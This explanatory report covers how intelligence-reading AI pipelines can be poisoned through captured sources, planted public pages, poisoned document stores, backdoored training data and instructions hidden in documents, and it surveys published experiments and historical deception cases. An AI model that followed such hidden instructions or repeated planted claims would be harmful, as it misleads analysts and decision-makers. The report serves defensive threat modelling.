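# Using possibly poisoned sources when machine learning systems read intelligence data

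## How intelligence reports reach a machine-written summary

Intelligence services gather information that decision-makers cannot get themselves. They might recruit someone who sits in on a foreign cabinet's discussions to inform a minister, or photograph an enemy's missile site from orbit for a military planner. In *AI and expertise*, an essay for the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin calls this a delegation, in which decision-makers hand over both the observing and the interpretation of what is observed.

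Both jobs involve more material than people can read, so services pass part of the reading to machine learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. The cybersecurity chief of the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, expects AI to speed up tasks that now take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

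An adversary who knows or guesses that a machine will read a report first can tailor the material to that machine. *Poisoning* means deliberately placing or altering material so that a system that learns from it or reads it makes errors. An intelligence service needs a way to keep using sources, some of which may be poisoned, and still give decision-makers useful answers.

Here, a *source* is a person, outlet, sensor or organisation that reports come from. A *report* is one item the system takes in, such as an article, cable, post or image description. A *claim* is a single statement about the world in a report. A *root* is the original observation or fabrication behind a claim in one or more reports. Many reports can share one root, and failing to notice when they do causes a good deal of trouble.

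### A battery at a port

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a country has moved an air-defence battery (a unit of radars and missile launchers that shoots down aircraft) to one of its ports. Before reading anything new, she puts the chance at 20%. This is her *prior probability*, equivalent to odds of 1 to 4. She then receives ten reports.

| Reports | Source | Battery at the port? | Where the claim comes from |
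|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Six websites | Yes | One anonymous post, which all six repeat |
| 1 | Regional newspaper | Yes | The paper's own correspondent |
| 1 | Partner intelligence service | Yes | The partner's human source |
| 1 | Port official | No | The official's own statement |
| 1 | Commercial satellite company | No | An image of the port |

In this invented case, eight reports support the claim that the battery arrived and two contradict it. Counting only original sources narrows the lead to three to two, and even that assumes that the correspondent and the human source each found out independently, which nobody has checked yet. Neither count settles the matter. The satellite may have passed over before the battery arrived, and the official may have orders to deny it.

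### From collection to the analyst

*The intelligence cycle*, the CIA's account of its work, lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination to the policymaker, who may then ask more questions. A *pipeline* is the chain of steps in the middle of that cycle that takes a report from collection, through storage, retrieval and summarising, to the analyst. The regional newspaper's article is a convenient example to follow through the pipeline.

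First, a program periodically checks a newspaper's site and copies any new articles. One model translates each article, and another sorts it by topic and ranks it by importance. For other kinds of material, a model transcribes speech or describes images. The later steps may receive only a sentence or two about a satellite image ("no launch vehicles visible on the quay"), in which case they have no access to anything the description leaves out.

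In storage, the pipeline cuts the article into passages and files each one with a label giving its outlet, date, language and address. It usually also files an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a model computes from the passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If the label doesn't record that the correspondent was on the quay, or that six websites copied one post, later steps have to infer this or run without it.

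*Retrieval* is the step that picks stored or online documents for a language model to read before it answers. The analyst types her question, the pipeline computes an embedding for it, and a search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest. A second model often re-ranks the results. (Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.) Closeness measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether it is true, so a planted article that uses the analyst's wording may well rank above a careful, hedged one.

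A language model called the *summariser* then turns many reports into one text for an analyst. It takes in the question, some instructions and the retrieved passages as one long stretch of text, and produces a few paragraphs. It may reduce the newspaper article to half a sentence, such as "local media also report launchers near the container terminal". "Local media" could then mean one correspondent, six websites, or all seven.

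The analyst is usually the last reader in the chain. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) describes the core of the analyst's work as sense-making, which includes adjudicating between competing interpretations, assessing confidence and raising dissent. An analyst can't do any of this well without knowing where each claim came from. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document usually omits the source biases the analyst weighed. So when one service's finished report becomes another service's input, as with the partner's report in the port case, the second service may get the conclusion without the reservations. Some reports now have no human in the chain at all. The CIA has created one, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

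### SmartBook, a published example

*SMARTBOOK* (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports from news articles, tested mainly on coverage of the war in Ukraine. The paper is old by the standards of the field, but it explains every step.

SmartBook divides time into two-week spans and groups the news summaries in each span into major events by the distinctive words they share. A small language model writes a headline for each event, and the system searches Google News for that headline to find more articles. GPT-4 then drafts strategic questions that a senior analyst might ask about the event, and another model removes duplicates. For each question, a question-answering model extracts sentences that seem to contain an answer, and a further model scores each passage from 0 to 1 on whether it answers the question. GPT-4 uses the five highest-scoring passages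 to write a summary with citations. The analyst can open any claim in the summary, read the context it came from and see a rating of the outlet's political slant.

The scoring compares passages with the question and ignores where they came from, so in the port case five near-identical website articles could fill all five places. The satellite image would then not reach the summariser, and even a competent model would produce a summary describing the evidence as unanimous.

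Ten analysts tried the system, and eight judged its information accurate and reliable. An expert analyst then edited 94 summaries until they met professional standards. The expert left 15% of them untouched, and the changes to the rest were nearly all additions, with insertions at 49.6% and deletions at 2.3%. These results are decent evidence that the summaries were useful as drafts, but hardly any evidence about poisoned material, because Reddy and colleagues planted none. They also say they did not rigorously assess the credibility of the news sources or verify the claims, which they considered outside the scope of the work. They propose adding a "verification score" for each claim in the future.

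In the user study, analysts scrutinised SmartBook's sources thoroughly at first, but relied less on these checks as they got used to the system. People treat new colleagues in much the same way, and this is reasonable when mistakes are accidental. But it benefits an adversary who can wait to poison the sources until analysts are checking them less.

Such tools soon went into service. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) describes Osiris, a CIA tool that by then gave thousands of analysts annotated summaries of openly available material. By late 2026, the US military was using its Maven Smart System for work that included targeting decisions, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026). The CIA was by then planning to give its analysts AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments, according to Defense One's *CIA employees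 will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

### Poisoning, error, bias and invention

A summary can mislead without any adversary being involved, and the remedies differ with the cause.

A correspondent may honestly mistake a crane under a tarpaulin for a launcher. Such errors tend to vary between observers, so a second observer will often correct them. Poisoned reports, however, all mislead in the same direction, and the adversary can supply the second observer too.

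Bias is a consistent slant in what a source notices or how it words things. The port official, for example, may habitually play down anything military. An analyst who knows about the slant can allow for it, and SmartBook's slant ratings are meant to help her do this. The ratings would not help much against a false report planted in an outlet with no slant.

The model can also make up information, which engineers call *hallucination*. In the SmartBook study, a rival method that combined web search with a language model produced the claim that both Russia and Ukraine had been using Iranian-made Shahed drones, which the researchers marked as hallucinated. Of the SmartBook errors that the expert classified, 18.6% were inaccurate information, meaning content that did not reflect the input passages. Caballero and Jenkins warn that in an armed conflict, hallucinations may have a catastrophic effect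 if the summaries inform senior decisions.

A reader can easily confuse invention with poisoning, since both put a false sentence in the summary. She can tell them apart by checking the source passages, which support a poisoned claim but not an invented one. The citation beside a poisoned claim is correct, so better citations and models that stick more closely to their sources reduce invention but not poisoning, and a more faithful summariser will even reproduce a planted claim more accurately.

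The word "poisoning" has a narrow and a wide sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning, uses it mostly for attacks during training, when an adversary inserts or modifies some of the examples from which a model learns. NIST (2025) has a separate heading, *indirect prompt injection*, for attacks through the outside material a model reads, including the poisoning of a document store that a finished model consults. It also excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that arise without an adversary. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) defines data poisoning more widely, as the intentional manipulation of training datasets, ready-made models or "upstream knowledge repositories". The wider sense suits intelligence work, where most of the danger lies in what a finished model reads. INSS adds that the user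 may never see the original manipulation, only its later effects in a search result or a model's output.

### Resilience as the aim

Finding and removing bad sources is worth trying, but it is unlikely to work every time. A *captured source* is one whose reports an adversary controls, whether or not the source knows it. The partner service's informant could be captured even if the service acts in good faith. A captured source can send true reports for years before sending a false one when it matters, so there may be nothing false to detect until then.

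A second aim is resilience. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the institute's AI risk management framework, includes "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. The framework defines resilient systems as those that can withstand unexpected adverse events, or can "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. Security is a related but distinct property that depends on mechanisms to prevent unauthorised access and use. For a pipeline that reads intelligence, resilience means keeping the damage from bad sources small and visible.

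The port case gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose an adversary planted the anonymous post and no filter catches it. Without the six websites, the evidence would be two reports against two. A summariser that counts reports gets eight against two, so the planted post adds six votes. One that counts roots gets three against two, so the post adds only one. The post still pushes the answer the wrong way, but much less. The summary also states that six of the eight supporting reports repeat one anonymous post, so the analyst can see what the answer depends on and discount it, even though neither she nor the software has established that the post is false.

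### What the public can know

Government pipelines are mostly secret. Defense One describes a CIA deputy director's speech on the agency's use of AI as a "rare public glimpse", and the speech contained no measurements. The SmartBook team had trouble finding analysts who could take part without breaching confidentiality agreements. They recruited through their existing networks, and their participants came mainly from military intelligence.

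Published experiments come from neighbouring fields. Some use cyber threat intelligence, the reports on malware and hacking groups that security teams share. Others test web research agents, which are language models that search and read the web on their own, or question-answering systems on questions with known answers. Poisoned material should be harder to plant in a classified store, which has fewer sources than the open web and where people vet more of them. But the adversaries are foreign intelligence services with money and years to spend, which should make planting easier, and the public evidence does not settle which effect is larger. A success rate from an experiment on web pages therefore shows that a weakness exists, but is a poor guide to how often the same attack would work inside an agency.

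## Finding where false material can enter

A *threat model* is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know about it and what they can reach. A team needs one before it chooses safeguards, because each safeguard covers only some of the ways false material can enter. For example, a filter that checks web articles for signs of forgery will not catch a false report from a trusted informant.

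### Drawing up the threat model

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on systems that retrieve documents, describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to start with the goal, and to write it down as the sentence that the adversary would like the analyst's summary to contain or leave out. Four aims cover most cases:

- Plant a belief. The summary places the battery at the port when it is somewhere else.
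- Hide a fact. The battery is at the port, and the summary omits the reports of it or plays them down.
- Flood the analyst. Reports of batteries at a dozen ports arrive in one week, and nobody has time to check them all.
- Discredit an honest source. The correspondent did see launchers, but planted "corrections" make the newspaper look unreliable.

In the port case, the adversary might want its neighbours to believe in a battery that doesn't exist, since that belief keeps some aircraft away at almost no cost. It might equally want to hide a real one. The threat model therefore has to cover the official's denial and the satellite image as well as the eight "yes" reports.

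An attacker's knowledge is harder to establish. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) lists what an attacker might know about a machine learning model: its training data, features, learning algorithm, training objective and final parameters. The hypothetical attacker in the paper has no direct access to any of these and approximates the training data with public posts. An intelligence service should probably assume its attacker knows a bit more, because a foreign service that never sees the pipeline can still guess which topics analysts ask about, use the same search engines and run similar language models.

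An adversary's capability depends mostly on access. For each place where material comes in, the team asks what access the adversary would need, how long the effect would last and who could notice. The team should consider many kinds of adversary. In the INSS study *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) includes states, criminals, commercial competitors, insiders and people with few resources. He argues that an operation may only require placing corrupted material where future systems are likely to take it in.

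### Sources and public pages

The most direct way for an adversary to introduce false material is to capture a source, either by recruiting, threatening or deceiving a person or by taking over an outlet's publishing system. An adversary can also deceive a sensor without corrupting the company that runs it, for example by hiding a launcher from a satellite under a warehouse roof. Capturing a human source is slow and risky, but the effect can last as long as the service trusts that source. The source's handlers are best placed to notice the capture. In the port case, they work for the partner service, so the analyst can't question them directly, and the pipeline receives only a well-formed report from a channel with a good record.

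An attacker needs far less access to plant false material on a public page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that turn one question into many web searches and then write a report with citations. The searches vary from run to run, so an attacker can't predict them. But the researchers found that the same few pages kept turning up for related questions, and that many of these were pages anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. Such pages made up 17–23% of everything the agents retrieved.

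Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three openly available agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-written page that came up most often and added about 13 words recommending something fictitious, such as a restaurant. They made the change inside their own software as the search result came back, so no false text reached the web.

| Agent | Retrieved the page (all runs) | Cited it (all runs) | Named the planted item (all runs) | Cited it (runs that retrieved it) | Named the item (runs that retrieved it) |
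|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 72.5% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |

The naming rate matters most to an analyst, because an agent can cite a page without repeating the planted claim. (The paper's abstract calls 38–51% a citation rate, but in its results that range is the naming rate among runs that retrieved the page.) The overall naming rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the naming rate among runs that retrieved the page. Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the item in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. A defender can try to lower either rate, by making retrieval depend less on pages anyone can edit or by making the writing step handle their content more cautiously.

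The agents were reading search snippets of about 25 words, so the thirteen added words made up a good part of what they saw from that page. Zhang and colleagues also tried full Reddit threads, adding about 130 words at the end of three threads per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but they still named the item in 30–53% of the runs that retrieved it.

Results also varied by topic. The agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of the runs that retrieved the page, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. The researchers suspect that the language model was warier of an unknown cryptocurrency. If so, the agents would probably repeat a claim that a battery has moved to a port where people already half expect one at a rate closer to that of the roadside company. For weight-loss supplements, where official health sites seemed to dominate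 the search results, the agents hardly ever retrieved the page.

One reason to expect lower rates in an intelligence pipeline is that other reports may contradict a false one. Two of the ten port reports deny that the battery arrived, whereas no source contradicts a made-up restaurant. Another is that all three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because that would have required publishing false text, but they counted the agents' citations. Pages anyone can edit accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

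Newer models, however, have a related weakness on questions of fact. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) took real datasets on subjects such as racial disparities in traffic stops, altered them to support a chosen conclusion, and placed them in repositories that looked public to the agents. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to research each subject, without mentioning any dataset. The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In just under half of all runs, they reported the planted conclusion with no caveat, and they flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Altering data to deny a finding worked about as well as altering it to exaggerate one.

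In that study, altered data could also discredit an honest source. When agents retrieved both the genuine dataset and the altered one, they sometimes questioned the methods behind the genuine one and accepted the forgery. Collecting more evidence therefore won't always correct the error. However, instructing the agents to follow a structured check of where each dataset came from cut the rate of false conclusions stated without caveats to zero.

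How long a planted comment survives depends on the site's moderators and on how quickly search engines pick up changes, and Zhang and colleagues measured neither. The moderators may well be the first people able to notice the comment, but they work for the site and have no reason to tell an intelligence service.

### The stored collection

Once a pipeline copies a page, changing or deleting the original doesn't change the copy. A website might delete the anonymous post about the battery within a day, while the pipeline keeps six articles repeating it and serves them to analysts for years. The team that runs the store is best placed to notice this, provided it recorded each item's address and date and sometimes compares the copy with the live page.

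PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, made this kind of attack well known. They inserted about five texts per target question into a store of documents to make a language model give an answer they had chosen. Tran and colleagues explain that one part of each text made the search likely to pick it, and the other part steered the model towards the false answer. In a system like SmartBook, five such texts could displace everything else the search would have picked.

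The attacker must pick the question in advance and be able to write to the store, and a foreign service may not meet these requirements. Zhang and colleagues say that assuming write access is often unrealistic for private or curated collections, and they are right about a classified archive where staff vet each item. But a crawler that files every article from a newspaper's site lets anyone who can publish there add to the store without breaking into it.

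Planted texts don't have to be false. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a test in which all the added documents argue for one side of a debate. The researchers added two to seven documents per topic and side to a collection of about 52,000, and had two people check a sample for factual problems. In the port case, an adversary could plant several accurate articles about the harbour's shallow berths and its lack of military housing. A fact-checker would pass each one, but together they would make the battery's arrival seem unlikely.

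### How one error leads to the next

A pipeline that learns from its own past output can make a short-lived deception last. Shafee and colleagues traced how this might happen in cyber threat intelligence, where security teams watch public posts for news of hacking and software flaws. In the pipeline they describe, a classifier picks out posts about security, an analyst confirms the resulting alerts, and the confirmed alerts become training examples for the next version of the classifier.

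The researchers started with 11,074 genuine security posts from Twitter. They had ChatGPT-4o rewrite each one to still look like a security warning but no longer describe a threat. Three cybersecurity professionals removed the 1,340 least convincing fakes. A specialised classifier accepted 97% of the fakes as security posts. ChatGPT-4o, when used as a classifier, accepted 75%, even though it had written them.

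One test of flooding used a model to paraphrase each genuine post ten times. The classifier let through 88% of the paraphrases, about 98,000 posts. The paraphrases need not be false to cause trouble, because each real warning now appears alongside up to ten copies. An analyst with six near-identical articles about one battery has a mild form of the same problem.

The researchers then retrained the classifier over seven rounds, adding a total of 9,402 fakes, labelled as genuine, to the training data. Its F1 score fell from 0.93 after the first round to 0.57 after the last. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are relevant with the share of relevant posts that are flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. By the last round, the classifier missed about half of the genuine security posts, so the planted fakes were also hiding real alerts. The score was still about 0.90 after 4,500 fakes,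 and a team watching only overall accuracy might not have worried.

The evidence in this account is weakest on whether analysts would let fake posts through. Shafee and colleagues ran the attacks separately, not through one working pipeline. The professionals knew that every post was fake and judged only whether it resembled a security post. Analysts at work can look up a software flaw and find that it doesn't exist. The retraining result therefore gives a fair picture of what happens if thousands of fakes get past analysts, but little idea of how many would.

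### What a model learned before it arrived

A language model is trained in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly of web pages. Developers measure the collection in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). *Fine-tuning* continues the training on smaller sets, for instance to make the model follow instructions. To poison either stage from outside, an adversary has to publish material where a developer will collect it, probably months or years ahead. The effect can last as long as the model is in use. Only the developer can inspect the training data, and there is too much of it to read in full.

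*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. People had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that contained a *trigger*, a particular string of characters, followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish on seeing the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

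Souly and colleagues tested whether poisoned training data could make a model produce gibberish, switch from English to German or, in fine-tuning, comply with harmful requests, each in response to a trigger. Their experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a model repeat a false claim. The training data contains no other examples of a made-up trigger to counteract the poisoned ones, but a false claim about a well-known port has to compete with every accurate page about that port. Further training on clean text also weakened the effect, and the team did not test whether it survives the rest of a developer's process.

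*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely automated comments on ordinary web pages are to reach the training data. In a large public crawl, 3.4% of pages had comment sections. In a simulation, 71.9% of comments planted there survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13% chance of success per page tried. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final collection would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software.

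Graf and colleagues then trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Such a preference is closer to a belief than gibberish is, but it still isn't a fact. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company in 52.5% of comparisons without poisoning and in 71.5% when planted text made up 0.1% of its training data. Fine-tuning to follow instructions removed most of the effect, leaving the poisoned model at 54.0% and the clean one at 51.3%. Even the lowest dose they tried, 0.001%, is roughly 10,000 short comments for that model. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try several million pages.

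Adding clean data to dilute poisoned data can make the poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one included the name Michael. The resulting model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests included other names or no name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

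The proposed explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model has no reason to connect the odd behaviour with the name until it also sees clean examples of the same task. The experiments covered traits such as language and tone, not facts, and the effect depended on a trigger that the clean data lacked. Still, a team that tests a suspicious batch of documents by training a model on that batch alone could miss that it is harmful.

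The best evidence on models' factual beliefs comes from experiments with much higher poisoning ratios. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued a model's pretraining on plausible false claims. At ratios of 50–100%, more than 55% of its answers changed from the true claim to the false one, with no broad drop in performance that would have revealed the change.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examines what happens after the model has learned the falsehood. One experiment used real Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, 1.76% of the training text, and asked it for summaries, opinions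 and briefings about the fires. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Public briefings were affected most, with seven of nine asserting the arrests. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183, so searching for that number would have missed more than half of them.

Tian and Rizoiu also taught eight models false capital cities, with 1,000 false statements for each country. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital in at least 95.8% of comparisons. A fixed rule then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements, though other mistakes also increased. Further training on the true capitals did not reliably undo the damage. In one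 experiment, it restored the direct answers almost completely, but the rule then picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With models that had the same correction but no poisoning, the rule was right 88.4% of the time. Most of the accuracy survived when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them.

So false training text can change what a model states as fact, even in a briefing where nobody asked about the false claim. The doses look more like what a service would introduce by fine-tuning a model on its own contaminated archive than like a few hundred pages in the whole web. In the port case, the training data of a model finished in the spring can't cover a battery that moved last week. Training data is better suited to planting false claims about things that change slowly, such as which outlets are reliable or whether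 the port could take launchers. Hershkovitz warns that such a manipulation can also lie dormant until a crisis, when nobody has time to look for it.

### Instructions hidden in documents

The false material described so far works by being treated as evidence. A document can also contain instructions telling the language model how to treat the evidence, which is called indirect prompt injection. Because the summariser's real instructions arrive in the same stretch of text as the documents, the model may follow a line in a document as if the analyst had typed it.

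*When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026) warns people who investigate with openly available material that a source might contain instructions to the system reading it, for example to treat the source as reliable, leave out certain names or stop looking for contradictions. The analyst may never see the instruction, because it can be placed in a part of a web page, PDF or spreadsheet that software reads and people normally don't. Dekens expects the result to be a clean, plausible summary with one awkward post missing. He offers this as a practitioner's judgement, without measurements.

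An adversary needs the same access to plant the instruction as to plant any other document the pipeline reads, and the instruction can take effect each time retrieval picks that document. It could also do wider damage than a false claim. Other reports can outweigh a false claim about the battery, but an instruction to ignore denials could remove the port official and the satellite image from the summary, whatever they contained. The danger grows if the model can also send messages or change files. A person could find the instruction by opening the raw file and looking for text that doesn't belong, and software could run the same check before the model reads anything.

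### The threat table for the port

The table below applies these questions to the ten reports. It assumes that the pipeline copies public websites automatically, receives the partner's reports over a secure link and uses a language model from a commercial developer. The entries are possibilities to check, since nobody yet knows whether any report is false. For a question about an event last week, the public page and the hidden instruction deserve attention first, because an adversary can plant either one quickly and with few resources. The partner's informant comes next, because capturing an informant takes much longer, though a foreign service may have done it years ago.

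| Entry point | What could happen in the port case | Access the adversary needs | How long it lasts | Who could notice | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | The partner's informant passes on a false sighting, or the port official denies a real one on orders | Control over one person, or a way to deceive them | As long as the services trust the source | The partner's case officer, or an analyst who finds conflicting evidence | Plant a belief or hide a fact |
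| The public page | Someone invents the anonymous post, and six websites repeat it | An account on a public site | Until the sites remove it, and longer in copies | Site moderators, or an analyst who traces the six articles back | Plant a belief or flood the analyst |
| The stored collection | The six articles fill the places in the search results that the satellite image needed | None beyond the public page, or an insider who can edit the store | Until someone deletes the stored copies | The team that runs the store | Hide a fact |
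| The model's training data | Old web pages have taught the summariser that the satellite company's images are often out of date | Many web pages, published long before the model's training | As long as the service uses the model | The developer, or testers who compare several models | Discredit an honest source |
| Instructions hidden in a document | One website's article contains unseen text telling the summariser to leave out denials | The ability to publish anything the pipeline reads | Each time retrieval picks the article | Anyone who inspects the raw file | Any of the four |

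## What deliberate corruption has looked like

Adversaries planted false reports through trusted sources long before machines read intelligence. Two cases involving human sources are well documented, one from the Second World War and one from the years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Double-Cross

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's security service, caught or turned almost every German agent in the country. Those who cooperated kept reporting to Germany by radio and letter, and a British group called the Twenty Committee decided what they reported.

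Germany would have dropped agents who were always wrong, so the committee had to give away true information. It preferred facts that Germany already knew, could easily find out or would learn too late. In November 1942 Juan Pujol, a Spanish agent codenamed Garbo, wrote to his German controllers that a troop convoy had left Scotland painted in Mediterranean colours. The letter was postmarked before the Allied landings in North Africa but arrived after them. The Germans regretted the delay and praised the report.

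Garbo did much the same on D-Day, sending a radio warning early on 6 June 1944 that came too late to help the Germans. Three days later he reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Other controlled agents had described the same largely imaginary army in south-east England, so German officers who checked one agent against another were comparing reports that came from the same committee. Germany kept strong forces around Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much of that was due to the agents, but Germany awarded Garbo the Iron Cross that summer.

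Scored on past accuracy, Garbo would have ranked among Germany's best sources on 9 June, the day he sent his most damaging lie. But his most valuable true reports tended to arrive too late for Germany to use, which was a clue. A service can therefore ask how often a source has given it information that arrived in time to act on and did real harm to the other side. In the port case, the partner's informant may have an excellent record, and the analyst should ask the partner what that record consists of. Even this test can fail, since an adversary may give up something valuable to get a more valuable lie believed.

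### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had worked on lorry-mounted laboratories for making biological weapons. He had made this up, apparently on his own initiative.

The BND kept American officers away from Curveball and passed its accounts of the interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the US agencies, stated that Iraq had mobile plants for producing biological weapons. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, described the plants to the UN Security Council four months later. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the judgement had rested almost entirely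 on Curveball.

An American doctor who met him in May 2000 worried about his reliability. In autumn 2002 a BND official told a senior CIA officer that he might be a fabricator, and CIA officers argued about this for months. Powell's speech did not mention these doubts, and the CIA's director later said that nobody had told him about them. Powell also relied on three other sources for the mobile plants. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts who found it in the files saw no warning.

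The doubts about Curveball were correct, but they were raised in conversations and separate messages, and people who later handled his reports copied only the reports. A pipeline has the same fault if it stores warnings about sources separately from the passages those sources supplied. The warning needs to be attached to every passage from the source, and a later warning needs to reach existing copies and any summaries written from them.

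### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign aimed at machine readers is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, says that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, manages the network, as Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* reports.

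The sites targeted 49 countries in dozens of languages and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Few people read them. The Decoder found that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people.

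That conclusion is inferred from an enormous output and a tiny audience. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) has more direct evidence of intent. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan has his own network of sites, so his speech is better evidence that the idea was popular in Moscow than of what TigerWeb wants.

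### The dispute over its effect

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. These percentages are consistent with 450 answers, three per story from each chatbot. NewsGuard usually asks about a story in three ways: with a neutral question, with a leading question that assumes the story is true, and with a request to write it up, as a propagandist might.

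NewsGuard had found a similar rate in 2024 using 19 false stories from Dougan's network. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of the 570 answers contained explicit disinformation and another 29 repeated the false claim with a disclaimer, for a total of 31.75%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a very different result. In April 2025, less than seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, the team tested four chatbots with 13 prompts. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that the press had widely debunked, and five concerned details found only in the network's own stories, for example about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The team put every prompt to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of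 416 answers.

| | NewsGuard, 2024 | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the false claims | Dougan's 167 sites | Pravda network | Pravda network |
| Test material | 19 stories | 15 stories | 13 prompts |
| Chatbots | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 570 | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repetition | Repeating the claim, even with a disclaimer | Repeating the claim, with no full scoring rules published | Confirming the claim |
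| Repetition rate | 31.75% | 33.5% | 5% |

Scoring is one possible reason for the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for counting together claims that chatbots repeated and claims that they flagged as disinformation. But leaving out the 29 answers with disclaimers would have lowered the 2024 rate only to 26.7%. If NewsGuard scored the 2025 answers similarly, scoring explains a small part of the gap.

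The prompts probably explain more. Asking a chatbot to write up a false story tests whether it will help a propagandist, not how it would answer an analyst's question about a port. Alyukov and colleagues also describe NewsGuard's prompts as obscure and designed to evade safety filters. But five of their own 13 prompts came from NewsGuard and another five were just as narrow, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation either.

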